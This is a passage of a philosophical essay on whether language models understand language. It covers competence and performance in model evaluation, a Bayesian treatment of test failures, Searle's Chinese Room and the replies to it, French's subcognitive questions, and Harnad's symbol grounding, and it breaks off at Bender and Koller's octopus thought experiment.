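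*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024) points out that the original tests almost certainly appeared in the training data. That could also explain the original scores, so Ullman's result makes them poor evidence that GPT-3 could reason about beliefs. Ullman's result does not show that the model lacked this ability, since the changed stories might have been harder for some other reason.

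### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky addressed those other reasons in the 1960s by distinguishing competence, the capacity a person has, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence and ends it with the wrong verb has made a performance error but still knows the grammar of English.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence so that it can apply to machines without assuming they know anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success at a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student without competence performs well by cheating, or a competent student panics and performs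 badly.

Critics of language models constantly compare them to the student who cheats. Millière and Rathkopf observe that AI researchers almost never consider the student who knows the material but panics, although psychologists studying people consider both. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) describes a similar habit in linguistics, where people often assume that the models capture patterns of usage but not the competence beneath them. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers are trying to avoid anthropomorphism, or seeing human qualities where there are none. They think this aim is reasonable but has led to the opposite bias, taking any failure to show that a model lacks the capacity.

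An auxiliary factor is something other than a lack of the capacity being tested that makes a system fail the test. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds that affect language models: extra demands from the task, limits on computation when answering, and interference between mechanisms.

Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied an extra demand by testing models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. In one, they showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was the better English sentence. In the other, they asked no question and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences, counting it as correct if the grammatical sentence was more probable. They calculated each sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities the model gave to its successive tokens.

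The two methods gave different results, and comparing probabilities often gave better ones. A researcher who had only asked the question would have underestimated some models. Judging sentences is a separate skill from following the rules of grammar, and many people who always say "every child has" would struggle if asked to judge sentences.

Extra demands can also distort a comparison between models and people. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested whether models and people could match a verb to its subject when other clauses come between them, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". People did better than the models on the difficult sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had received the sentences with no explanation. When he repeated the comparison with a few examples in the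 models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

The objection that Lampinen's examples taught the models the task, rather than revealing an ability they already had, would also apply to the human subjects, who had practised too. The original result showed that people with training did better than models without it, which is much less interesting than the finding it seemed to support.

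The best-known failure of this sort is letter counting. Language models have often given the wrong number of r's in "strawberry", which has three. The model receives the word as tokens, each represented by a number, rather than as letters. The number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the token contains two r's, so the model can get this information only by learning the spelling from other text.

Grzankowski and colleagues therefore compare the mistake to a limit of perception, and think it supports no strong conclusion about what the model can do once it has the information. Someone who miscounts the windows of a distant building may still be able to count. A tester can check this explanation by typing the word with spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. If the model still miscounts, tokenization is probably not the whole problem.

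Limits on computation are less visible to the user. A standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces, and theoretical results show that this is too little for many problems in which each step depends on the one before. When the model writes out intermediate steps, it can use each step to produce the next, and it does more calculation in total. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student working out a sum with pen and paper instead of mentally. Developers now train some models to write out such steps before answering, and these models do better on difficult mathematics and science questions when they are allowed more steps.

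Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can do more calculation without writing anything, by repeatedly passing its internal state through the same part of the network. In one test sentence, someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars has to get larger jars because something was too big. The model had to choose whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big. With the same weights and the same sentence, it favoured the jars after a few passes and the glow sticks after more.

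Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the model had the competence but too little computation to show it. Understanding the sentence could also consist in the extra rounds themselves, so that the model understands it only after many rounds. That may well be right, but it still wouldn't follow from the wrong answer that the model could not understand the sentence. The inference would have to specify how much computation the system was allowed.

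Interference occurs when a system has a mechanism that would give the right answer, but another mechanism gets in the way. A bilingual child may miss a word on a vocabulary test because the word from her other language comes to mind first. Researchers have found something similar in small networks that learn arithmetic, where memorised answers can disrupt a general method of calculation.

### What belongs to the capacity

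An auxiliary factor has to be separate from the capacity the test is meant to measure, and people can disagree about where a capacity ends. Hu and Frank's case is clear because judging sentences is different from tracking grammar. It is less clear whether counting positions in an alphabet is part of reasoning by analogy, and one dispute about models and rearranged alphabets depends on the answer.

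Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem and illustrate it with belief. People generally feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs. If a theory makes this discomfort part of what a belief is, then a machine that feels nothing has no beliefs, however well it answers. If a theory requires only that the system make simple assertions or choose between actions according to circumstances, then a chess computer has beliefs. A test can't settle which theory is right, because what the test should measure depends on the theory.

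Understanding raises the same difficulty. ChatGPT had no clock when it announced that it was 12:42, and having a clock is plainly auxiliary to understanding what time is. But ChatGPT also failed to take the missing clock into account. Someone might regard that as a separate failure of self-knowledge, or might say that anyone who really understood "What time is it?" would realise that the answer has to come from somewhere. On the second view, getting the time wrong doesn't count against ChatGPT's understanding, because it had no clock, but confidently announcing a time does.

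The specificity problem hardly matters in extreme cases. Grzankowski and colleagues think that few sceptics would deny a system a capacity over one departure from human behaviour, and that even people who readily attribute minds to machines should count a sufficiently disastrous pattern of errors as strong evidence against doing so. The difficult cases are systems that make errors no person would make but match or outperform people on other tasks that seem to need the same capacity.

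### Failures that people share

People also make predictable mistakes on easy questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although they know the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Early or smaller language models often gave the same answer. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the models matched the question to a familiar pattern without checking its parts. Nobody concludes from the human mistake that people lack any understanding of the Bible story.

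They offer a similar explanation for models' mistakes on a riddle about a surgeon. A father dies in a car crash, his son needs an operation, and the surgeon refuses because the boy is the surgeon's son. The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have still given this answer when a user changed the story so that the mother dies in the crash, or when the text stressed that the surgeon is a man. One user took this to show that "AI is still at the point of pure regurgitation".

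False memories may be a further parallel. People who study a list containing "bed", "rest", "tired", "dream" and "wake" often report confidently that "sleep" was on it. The usual explanation is that each word activates related words in memory until the missing one seems familiar. Grzankowski and colleagues think this resembles cases where a language model states something false that fits the context. In people, at least, the mistake doesn't show that they can think only by association.

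These comparisons make it harder to argue that a mistake of this type rules out understanding, because people who understand also make such mistakes. They give much less reason to think that the models understand. We have separate evidence that people do, since a person who has just said "two" can usually say who built the Ark, and will see the mistake as soon as someone points it out. A tester could check whether a model does the same. Grzankowski and colleagues present the parallels only as suggestive, and acknowledge that people are less prone than the models to miss the changes in the surgeon riddle.

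### When an excuse is a good one

Auxiliary factors are so varied that a determined defender of a system's understanding could always find one to explain a failure. Suppose someone claims that the table of falling times in LOOK-UP understands gravity. When the table gives no answer for a time of one and a half seconds, the defender says that an unknown factor kept it from showing what it knows. If the defender can always say this, no failure could ever count against the claim. The same reply would also protect an equally silly claim about a thermostat.

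Millière and Buckner argue that linguists who attribute a human speaker's errors to limited memory or attention also need independent evidence that those limits caused the errors. Otherwise they may be inventing the limits to protect a theory from contrary results. Millière and Buckner add that such evidence is rarely available even for human speakers, and that many cognitive scientists doubt that competence and performance are as separate as Chomsky's followers suppose. So it would be unfair to demand evidence only when the errors being excused are a machine's.

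The experiments on grammar and on glow sticks are examples of independent evidence. In each case the researchers named a factor, changed it while keeping the question the same, and saw the results improve. They could have found no improvement, which would have counted against the excuse. Researchers can also look inside a model for information that its answer failed to use. Van Duijn and colleagues consider this stronger evidence if changing that information also changes the answer.

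The change must not give away the answer. A few examples of the task are acceptable if the human subjects had them too. Success on a prompt that walks a model through every step is weaker evidence of understanding, because the person who wrote the prompt may have done the part that required it.

Marcus has little patience for any of these defenses. He accepts that a clever user can no doubt get a picture without elephants by writing an elaborate prompt, but thinks the question is whether systems reliably deliver what people ask for. He is right for someone deciding whether to depend on a product, since the cause of a failure makes little difference to them. But a system can be unreliable and still have the capacity, just as a student who panics in every exam can still know the material. Marcus's point is stronger if understanding is an ability, because a capacity that appears only under very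 narrow conditions may be too limited to count as the ability people had in mind.

In the elephant case, it would also help to know which part of the system failed. If one component interprets the request and another draws the picture, the first might encode that there should be no elephant and the second might still draw one. Anyone who offered this possibility as an excuse would have to test it.

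### How much one failure should change

Probabilities make the effect of an auxiliary factor easier to see. Let U stand for "the system understands" and F for "it fails this question". Bayes' theorem gives the probability of understanding after a failure:

P(U | F) = P(F | U) × P(U) / [P(F | U) × P(U) + P(F | not U) × P(not U)]

Suppose an observer thinks a system is as likely to understand as not, so that P(U) is 0.5. She thinks it would fail the question with probability 0.1 if it understands and 0.6 if it doesn't. These figures are invented for the example. If the system fails, the probability that it understands drops to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or about 0.14.

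In a hypothetical group of 200 systems, 100 understand and 100 do not. Ten of the systems that understand fail the question, as do 60 of those that don't, so only 10 of the 70 failures come from systems that understand. After a single failure, the observer therefore moves from even odds to a probability of about 0.86 that the system does not understand. That is a fairly strong belief, but she still can't rule out understanding. A correct answer would have moved her less, to a probability of 0.69 that the system understands, because 40 of the systems without understanding also answer correctly.

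Now suppose she learns that the question involved counting letters, and decides that even a system with understanding would fail it half the time. The 0.1 becomes 0.5, and the same failure lowers the probability of understanding only from 0.5 to 0.45. The answer looks just as foolish, but it is now very weak evidence because she expects systems with understanding to fail nearly as often as systems without it.

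This assumes that the letters cause no extra trouble for systems without understanding. If they instead turn the same proportion of right answers into wrong ones in both groups, 78 of the systems without understanding will fail and the probability will be 0.39. The failure is then somewhat stronger evidence than it was at 0.45, but still far weaker than at 0.14. To use the theorem, an observer has to ask how a factor affects both kinds of system, which people who offer excuses seldom do.

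Repeated failures can sometimes solve the problem. With the original figures, if the system fails a second question, and if for each kind of system failing one question doesn't change the chance of failing the other, then one of the 10 systems that understood but failed will fail again, as will 36 of the 60 without understanding. The probability that the system understands drops to 1 in 37, or about 0.03, and a few more such failures would make it negligible.

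But this calculation is wrong if both questions ask for the number of r's in a word. A system that understands but failed the first question because of how it splits words into tokens will probably fail the second for the same reason. In the extreme case, all 10 and all 60 fail again, and the probability stays at 0.14 however many words the tester tries. Many screenshots of models miscounting letters may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

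Under different assumptions, a long run of failures can even be evidence of understanding. Suppose systems without understanding guess, failing each question independently with probability 0.6, while one in ten systems with understanding has an obstacle that makes it fail every time. The chance of failing all ten questions is then about 0.006 for a guesser and 0.1 for a system with understanding. Ten failures out of ten would raise the probability of understanding to 0.94, because a guesser would probably have answered at least one question correctly. Real systems without understanding often fail just as consistently as those with an obstacle, so the effect should be smaller in practice, but perfect failure on one narrow type of question is still a reason to look for an obstacle.

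Repeated failures are stronger evidence that a model lacks understanding when they have no other likely cause in common. A tester who doubts that a model understands cholera could ask it to choose a treatment, to predict what happens to a patient who gets antibiotics but no fluids, and to find the mistake in a doctor's treatment plan. She could ask some questions in plain language and others as multiple choice, and give the model plenty of room to work out its answers. If it got them all wrong but could answer equally long questions in the same formats about other diseases, neither the wording nor the computing limit would be likely to explain the failures.

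## The Chinese Room

Questions like the ones about cholera can expose a lack of understanding only if the system gets some of them wrong. In 1980 Searle imagined a system that answers them all correctly, and argued that it would still understand nothing.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, pictured himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. Someone passes in a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch follows, with more rules that tell him which symbols to pass back out. He can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, and the third questions, and they call the symbols he passes out answers, but he knows none of this. He does by hand what SAM, the Yale restaurant program, did on a computer.

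Searle then supposes that the programmers become so good at writing rules, and he so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, even though he still doesn't know that one of the symbols means "hamburger".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar story that Anatoly Mickevich published in Russian in 1961. In it, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

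Searle was arguing against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. In outline, his argument runs:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run this program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect and doesn't predict that anyone will write a program that produces them. If his argument works, failures such as MYCIN's are irrelevant to whether a system understands. If it doesn't, the room may or may not understand Chinese, and perfect answers could still be good evidence that it does.

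Even if the Chinese Room argument succeeds, it doesn't show that machines can't think, since Searle regarded brains as machines. It also leaves open that a computer might understand because of something other than its program, though Searle thought the Yale group's computer had nothing that he lacked in the room.

Searle also put forward a wider argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives his 1990 version, which runs roughly as follows:

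1. Programs are formal, or syntactic: they operate on symbols according to their shapes.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics: a thought about hamburgers is about hamburgers.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor suffices for it.
4. So programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor suffice for them.

The room supports premise 3, because the man has all the syntax but doesn't know what any of it means. But a running program is a physical process as well as a set of instructions. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the argument by applying it to baking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports. In his version, recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake.

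Searle had already replied to this kind of objection in 1980. He held that running a program adds only the power to produce the program's next step, and that someone could run the same program on water pipes and valves, which obviously understand nothing. People who accept Dretske's or Millikan's account of content won't find this obvious, because a state of some pipes could in principle indicate something or have a function. Premise 3 holds for symbols on a page, but whether it holds for a running machine depends on where meaning comes from, which the two sides dispute.

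### Who would understand the Chinese?

Searle's critics often reply that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. A comparison with chess makes this reply seem less odd. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program written as instructions for a person, who need not know the game or even that he is playing one. If the moves are good, it is natural to say that something there is playing chess, even though the person following the instructions can't play.

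Searle answered the systems reply by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The man would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Searle concluded that the system wouldn't understand any either, because everything in it is also in him.

The last step assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland rejects this assumption. He points out that parts of our brains may solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them ourselves.

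Searle had anticipated a similar reply and thought it begged the question. He argued that the man's English "subsystem" knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. The only reason to say the Chinese subsystem understands is that it produces good answers, and the dispute is over whether good answers are enough. He added that a stomach can also be described as processing information, yet nobody thinks it understands anything.

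Searle is right that the systems reply gives no independent reason to believe that the system understands, but his critics don't need one. He offers the man's ignorance of Chinese as proof that there is no understanding, so they only have to show that the man could be ignorant while something else understood.

The philosopher David Cole developed this into the virtual mind reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives his examples of questions that people outside the room might ask in Chinese: "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?", "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The answers come from the program and its database, not from Searle's beliefs and memories, so they will not report his height, breakfast or politics. Cole argues that if anyone understands the questions, it is somebody other than Searle, so asking Searle whether he understands them cannot settle whether anyone does.

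Cole doesn't think this somebody is the whole system either. The same program might answer questions in Korean as a person with different memories who denies knowing any Chinese. There would then seem to be two minds, and they couldn't both be identical to the one system running them.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that carrying out a procedure could create a disembodied understanding that doesn't affect the consciousness of the person carrying it out. Even if the answers aren't Searle's, they also might not be anyone else's. A novelist can give a character a height, a breakfast and opinions about Mao without creating a person who understands Chinese. The comparison is limited because a character can't answer a reader's new question unless the novelist thinks of the answer, whereas nobody in the room is thinking of answers. Still, Cole's examples show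 only that Searle's ignorance can't rule out a second mind, not that one exists, though this is enough to block the narrow argument.

### Robots and other minds

Some critics accept that the room understands nothing and propose connecting it to the world. They argue that the computer's symbols could come to mean something if the computer were inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied that he could take the computer's place inside the robot. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he sent out would move the arms, but he still wouldn't know what any of them meant.

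Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who defended computational theories of the mind, objected that a man passing symbols along is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world. Its failure doesn't show that every other kind would fail, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which kind was right. Searle also argued that the robot reply gives up strong AI, because it says that a program needs certain causal links to the world before it can understand. He seems right, since the reply defends the possibility of machines that understand but concedes that no program is enough by itself.

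According to the other minds reply, we know that other people understand Chinese only from what they say and do, so we should judge a computer by the same standard if it does equally well. Searle answered that the question is what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. If the room shows that the right behaviour can occur without understanding, then understanding must be something more than that behaviour.

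The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Searle's answer may be too short, because it raises a puzzle about evolution. Natural selection acts on behaviour. If creatures without understanding could behave exactly like creatures with it, selection couldn't favour the ones that understood, so it would be hard to explain why understanding evolved. Searle could reply that understanding happens to be how brains produce this behaviour, much as birds fly by flapping their wings although aeroplanes don't. That would explain why people understand, but their good answers would then be evidence of understanding only because we already know that people have brains.

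Searle agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would find it irresistible to credit it with intentionality, so long as we knew nothing else about it. He thought we would have no reason to do so once we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. But a complete account of a Chinese speaker's neurons might also explain everything she says, and nobody would conclude that she doesn't understand. Learning about the program stops the robot's behaviour from being evidence of understanding only if programs can't produce understanding, which is what Searle wanted the Chinese Room to prove. Anyone who thinks the proof fails can still treat good answers as evidence of understanding.

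Philosophers disagree about whether the argument is sound. Most at least accept Searle's assumption that the room answers every question well, but a few critics do not.

### Asking the room for the time

In 1993 the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argued that the room is impossible because the man could not correctly answer "What is the time?" A Chinese speaker must be able to answer such questions, but a fixed rule book cannot supply an answer that changes every minute. Ben-Yami considered several ways of giving the room this ability and concluded that each would also give it understanding. If he is right, no version of the room could pass for a Chinese speaker while understanding nothing.

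Searle could resist the first half of this. A Chinese speaker in the room might be as badly off as the castaway without a watch, and the rule book could supply the characters for "Sorry, I have no watch." However, if the questioner asks whether her last two notes arrived close together, a prisoner who reads Chinese can answer, which isn't possible with a fixed list of replies.

The second half is harder to assess, because it depends on how the room gets the time. Suppose there is a clock on the wall, and the man follows a rule in English to read it and find the matching Chinese symbols in a table. He would soon guess what the question meant, so he would understand a little Chinese. Now suppose the room instead has a small screen of unfamiliar symbols that change every minute, and he follows a rule to copy them whenever a certain string of squiggles arrives. He would give the right time without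 knowing that he was doing so. Ben-Yami could say that the room understands even though the man doesn't, but this is the systems reply, and it needs the same defence as before.

A language model whose harness supplies the time is much more like the room with the screen, since it only has to repeat text from its prompt. Search tools supply today's news in a similar way. So Ben-Yami's question about the time no longer distinguishes programs from speakers, and a correct answer is weak evidence of understanding, since a telephone speaking clock also gives the right time. A question that requires using the time would be more informative, such as whether someone twenty minutes from the station can still catch the 12:15.

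### Flugblogs

The cognitive scientist Robert French had a broader reason for thinking the room would fail. In *The Chinese Room* (2000), he compares Searle's premise to the assumption that cows are as big as the moon. An argument that starts from such an obviously false premise can be rejected without considering the rest.

French had developed this argument in 1988 and 1990 as an objection to the idea that a computer could pass the Turing test. He imagines an interrogator who prepares by putting a long list of strange questions to a sample of the population. The interrogator might ask people to rate "Flugblogs" from 0 to 10 as the name of a computer company, or as the name of big air-filled bags worn on the feet to cross swamps. Other questions might be whether "blutch" or "farfaletta" is the prettier word, and whether holding a gulp of Coca-Cola in your mouth feels more like pins and needles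 in your foot or cold water on your head. People's answers vary, but their averages follow a pattern because people have grown up with similar bodies and heard similar words. Most people choose pins and needles, for example. The interrogator then puts the same questions to the person and the machine, and identifies the person as the one whose answers are closer to the averages.

French called these questions subcognitive because they draw on associations people aren't aware of having. He argued that nobody could write rules for all of them. The rules would have to cover even made-up words, and a real computer has limited memory and speed. Only something that had experienced the world much as people do could consistently answer as a person would.

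This doesn't really refute Searle. French observes that if rules can't produce human answers, Searle was right about the kind of AI he was attacking, though for a different reason. But French's claim has the advantage over Searle's that people can test it.

The computer scientist Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried some of French's questions on a simple program, PMI-IR, which measured how often words occurred near each other on about 350 million web pages. French had asked how good "Flugly" would be as the name of a glamorous Hollywood actress, an accountant in a W. C. Fields film and a child's teddy bear. For the actress, the program calculated

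pages with "Flu…" near "actress" / pages with "actress"

where "Flu…" is any word that begins with those letters, and only pages containing "glamorous" count. The results were 1 in 12,216 for the actress, 4 in 21,682 for the accountant and 421 in 508,833 for the bear. Turney stretched these proportions onto a scale from 1 to 10, which gave ratings of 1, 2 and 10. French had expected the same order.

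However, the one page about a glamorous actress described an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board, and the program had found "actress" near "Fluid". The rating looked like one a person would give, but it had nothing to do with how "Flugly" sounds.

French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tested the program on new questions. It rated "lawyers as slimeballs" at 1.06 out of 10, slightly below "lawyers as kangaroos", whereas 26 undergraduates considered slimeballs one of the best comparisons on the list. They also had it rate twenty first names for a father and then for a mother. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.99, and "John" came top in both. The words "father" and "mother" appear in nearly the same contexts, and the program had no other information to distinguish them.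 The name ratings are much more revealing than the lawyer ratings, because knowing that mothers are women is part of understanding "mother".

French and Labiouse added that a better program wouldn't necessarily escape detection. The interrogator could try her questions on it in advance, drop those it answered like a person and keep the rest. She would run out of questions only if the program's answers matched people's on everything. Although this method is good for detecting machines, it is a poor test of whether they understand. An intelligent alien who had learned English perfectly might still misjudge "Flugblogs" or the feel of Coca-Cola. French agreed that the Turing test, used this way, is too strong to test intelligence in general.

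By 2012, French had become less sure that machines would fail. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test*, French (2012) asks readers to press their palms together with the two middle fingers folded down, then try to open each of the other pairs of fingers. A computer has no fingers, but he conceded that someone had almost certainly tried this and might have described the result online. He also thought that a machine with enough recordings of people's lives might build up associations like theirs.

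Researchers have since tested models on words similar to "blutch" and "farfaletta". In *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025) constructed 2,930 words that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen models whether each word suggested, for example, something sharp or something round. They derived the expected answers from earlier studies of how people rate individual speech sounds. On average, the models beat chance on 68.4 per cent of such scales. The best correlation between the models' results and those of human listeners was 0.579, where 1 would be a perfect match. So models without human bodies had picked up some of the associations that French had in mind, though their answers only partly matched those of people.

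Success on a single pair of words can be misleading. Most people match the made-up word "bouba" with a rounded shape and "kiki" with a pointed one. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) reports that MiniCPM-o-4.5, a model that accepts speech, called "bouba" rounded in 90 per cent of trials, as most people would, but also called "kiki" rounded in 84 per cent. Another model's answer depended on which option came first in the prompt.

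None of this work used French's own questions. They would now make a poor test because they have been in print for decades, often with the answers he expected, and a model could have been trained on them. No one has settled how models would perform against an interrogator as well prepared as his. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that people still disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test.

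Defenders of French can say that the models got their associations from text by people who had bodies, so human experience was still necessary. Turney replied to a similar objection in 2001 that access to the web doesn't give a computer a body. French ruled out a machine that could answer such questions without having lived a human life, but such a machine now looks much less far-fetched. This makes it harder to dismiss the Chinese Room as impossible, but it doesn't help Searle show that the room understands nothing.

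### From rule books to trained networks

Searle wrote about programs whose rules people had written by hand. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that his reasoning fails for language models, because they connect words with meanings and his rule book doesn't. A model represents a word as a long list of numbers, like coordinates on a map. On a map with two dimensions, deadliness and speed, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). Real models use thousands of dimensions, most of which have no simple labels, and words with related meanings tend to be close together. The model develops this map during training, without anyone writing it in.

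But Searle let the man have any formal program, and a language model can be one. His rule book could list the model's weights and the multiplications and additions to perform. If he looked up a symbol and found (8, 3), he wouldn't learn that it meant a snake, since nobody has told him what the axes stand for. He could therefore run the model without understanding any Chinese, just as he could with SAM's rules, and in this respect the narrow argument applies unchanged.

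A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs roughly that many multiplications to produce it, so a person working by hand at one multiplication a second would spend more than 3,000 years on a single token. Searle needs this to be possible only in principle, but the slowness should make us less confident in our intuitions about the scene. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made this point with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce such waves, but he waves it far too slowly for them to be visible.

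The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the original room understands nothing, and the philosopher Andy Clark agreed with him about the Yale programs. They thought that networks might be different, because a network works more like a brain, with many simple units operating at once. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Searle replied by imagining a gymnasium full of English speakers who each do a small part of the calculation. No one in the gym understands Chinese, and Searle found it obvious that the whole group doesn't either. Copeland objects that this again infers something about the whole from its parts. A Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in her brain does.

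Training gives Searle's critics more grounds for saying that something other than the man understands, but it doesn't refute Searle by itself, and it doesn't answer the systems reply for him either. SAM's script had nothing about why a customer might prefer lobster, but a trained network may contain a great deal of information about lobsters, restaurants and preferences, in a form that nobody wrote and the man couldn't recognise. On a model-based account of understanding, the question is whether the network has such a structure and uses it to produce its answers.

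We can't find out whether a model understands language by asking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, when someone asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it understood English words, it answered yes. When asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it answered that the argument did apply and that it didn't truly understand meaning. Asking Searle's room wouldn't help either, because it gives the answers a native speaker would and so would reply, in Chinese, that it understood every word.

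## Symbol grounding and the octopus thought experiment

When Searle's man looks up a symbol in his rule book, he finds only rules for handling other symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought that any system made purely of symbols has this problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he described someone who tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. She looks up a word and finds characters she can't read, looks those up and finds more, and never learns what any of them means.

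Harnad thought that someone who already spoke another language might just manage to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Scholars have deciphered ancient languages under similar conditions, drawing on a language they already spoke and on guesses about what an ancient people would be likely to write about. He thought the task would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, even with the whole of Chinese literature. A computer that only manipulates symbols also has no first language to draw on. Harnad's symbol grounding problem is how symbols could mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who read its output. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it stands for, other than further symbols.

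Harnad thought the lack of grounding explained a failure familiar to AI programmers of the time. A program might correctly answer questions about who did what in a scene, but fail to answer that a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. People don't have gaps like this, he wrote, and such mistakes cast serious doubt on whether the program knows anything at all. Adding a rule about telephones only gives the program more symbols defined by other symbols. Harnad's main argument also applies to programs that make no such mistakes. Like Searle, he held that a program could answer every question in Chinese correctly and still understand none of it.

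Harnad proposed grounding symbols in the senses. To tell two horses apart, a person can compare internal copies of the patterns they cast on the eye, which he called iconic representations. These copies don't show whether something is a horse, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. To identify a horse, a person needs a detector for the features that horses share and that mules and donkeys lack, which he called a categorical representation. He suggested that a neural network could learn such detectors from examples, with feedback about the right names. The word "horse" would then name a category that the system can identify.

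Suppose a system has learned "horse" and "stripes" in this way. It can now acquire a new word from a description alone:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who can identify horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight from the definition "a horse with stripes". The word "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". The same definition in the Chinese dictionary is useless to a reader who can identify neither horses nor stripes.

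Harnad's account requires more than the robot reply to Searle does. He didn't think engineers could build a complete symbol system and then attach a camera to it, because working out which things in the world each symbol refers to is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition.

### A thousand grounded words

Harnad, in *Language writ large* (2025), admits he is surprised by how much ChatGPT can do, but denies that it understands. He argues from the zebra example that a definition grounds a new word only for someone whose other words are already grounded, and that a model trained on text has no grounded words.

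Harnad and his colleagues have estimated how many words a person would need to know before learning the rest from definitions alone. They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define, and looked for the smallest set of words from which all the others could be reached. They left out words such as "if", which have grammatical uses but don't stand for anything. There are many such smallest sets, each containing about 1,000 words. Harnad warns that children don't learn a language by mastering one of these sets and then reading the dictionary, though he thinks something very roughly like that may happen over the school years.

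A language model can still ground words for its users. Harnad imagines a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. She can learn which are safe by trial and error, or someone can tell her which colours and shapes to look for, provided she knows what those words stand for. She could also learn this from a textbook or a language model, even if neither could recognise a mushroom. Harnad compares models to dictionaries, whose words depend on their writers' experience.

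This leaves him to explain why models do so much better than he expected. He offers some hunches about "benign biases" in very large bodies of text. For instance, what people do and don't say may follow patterns that resemble the world but are too large for any reader to notice. He thinks these patterns improve a model's answers without grounding its words.

Harnad held this standard before the blunders became rarer. In 1990 he already argued that conversation was an inconclusive test, and that the right one was whether a robot could both talk about things and deal with them as a person does. On his blog, in *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, he dismisses the idea of a "hybrid" of language model and robot. If the robot has learned its categories from the ground up, he writes, it amounts to a toddler with a dictionary. So for Harnad, no amount of correct text from a language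 model would count as understanding.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who study language and computation, brought a similar argument to language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, from its meaning. They define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to convey. E × I contains every pairing of an expression with an intent, and M contains only the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. M pairs "It's cold in here" with the intent to report the temperature and with the intent to get someone to close the window, but not with the intent to order lunch. Understanding an expression means working out the speaker's intent from it, usually with help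 from the situation. Bender and Koller stress that intents concern something outside language, such as the window.

"Climbing towards NLU: On Meaning, Form, and Understanding in the Age of Data" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates its argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He can't see the islands and knows no English, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and after listening for a long time he can predict how B will reply to A. Eventually he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A, pretending to be B.

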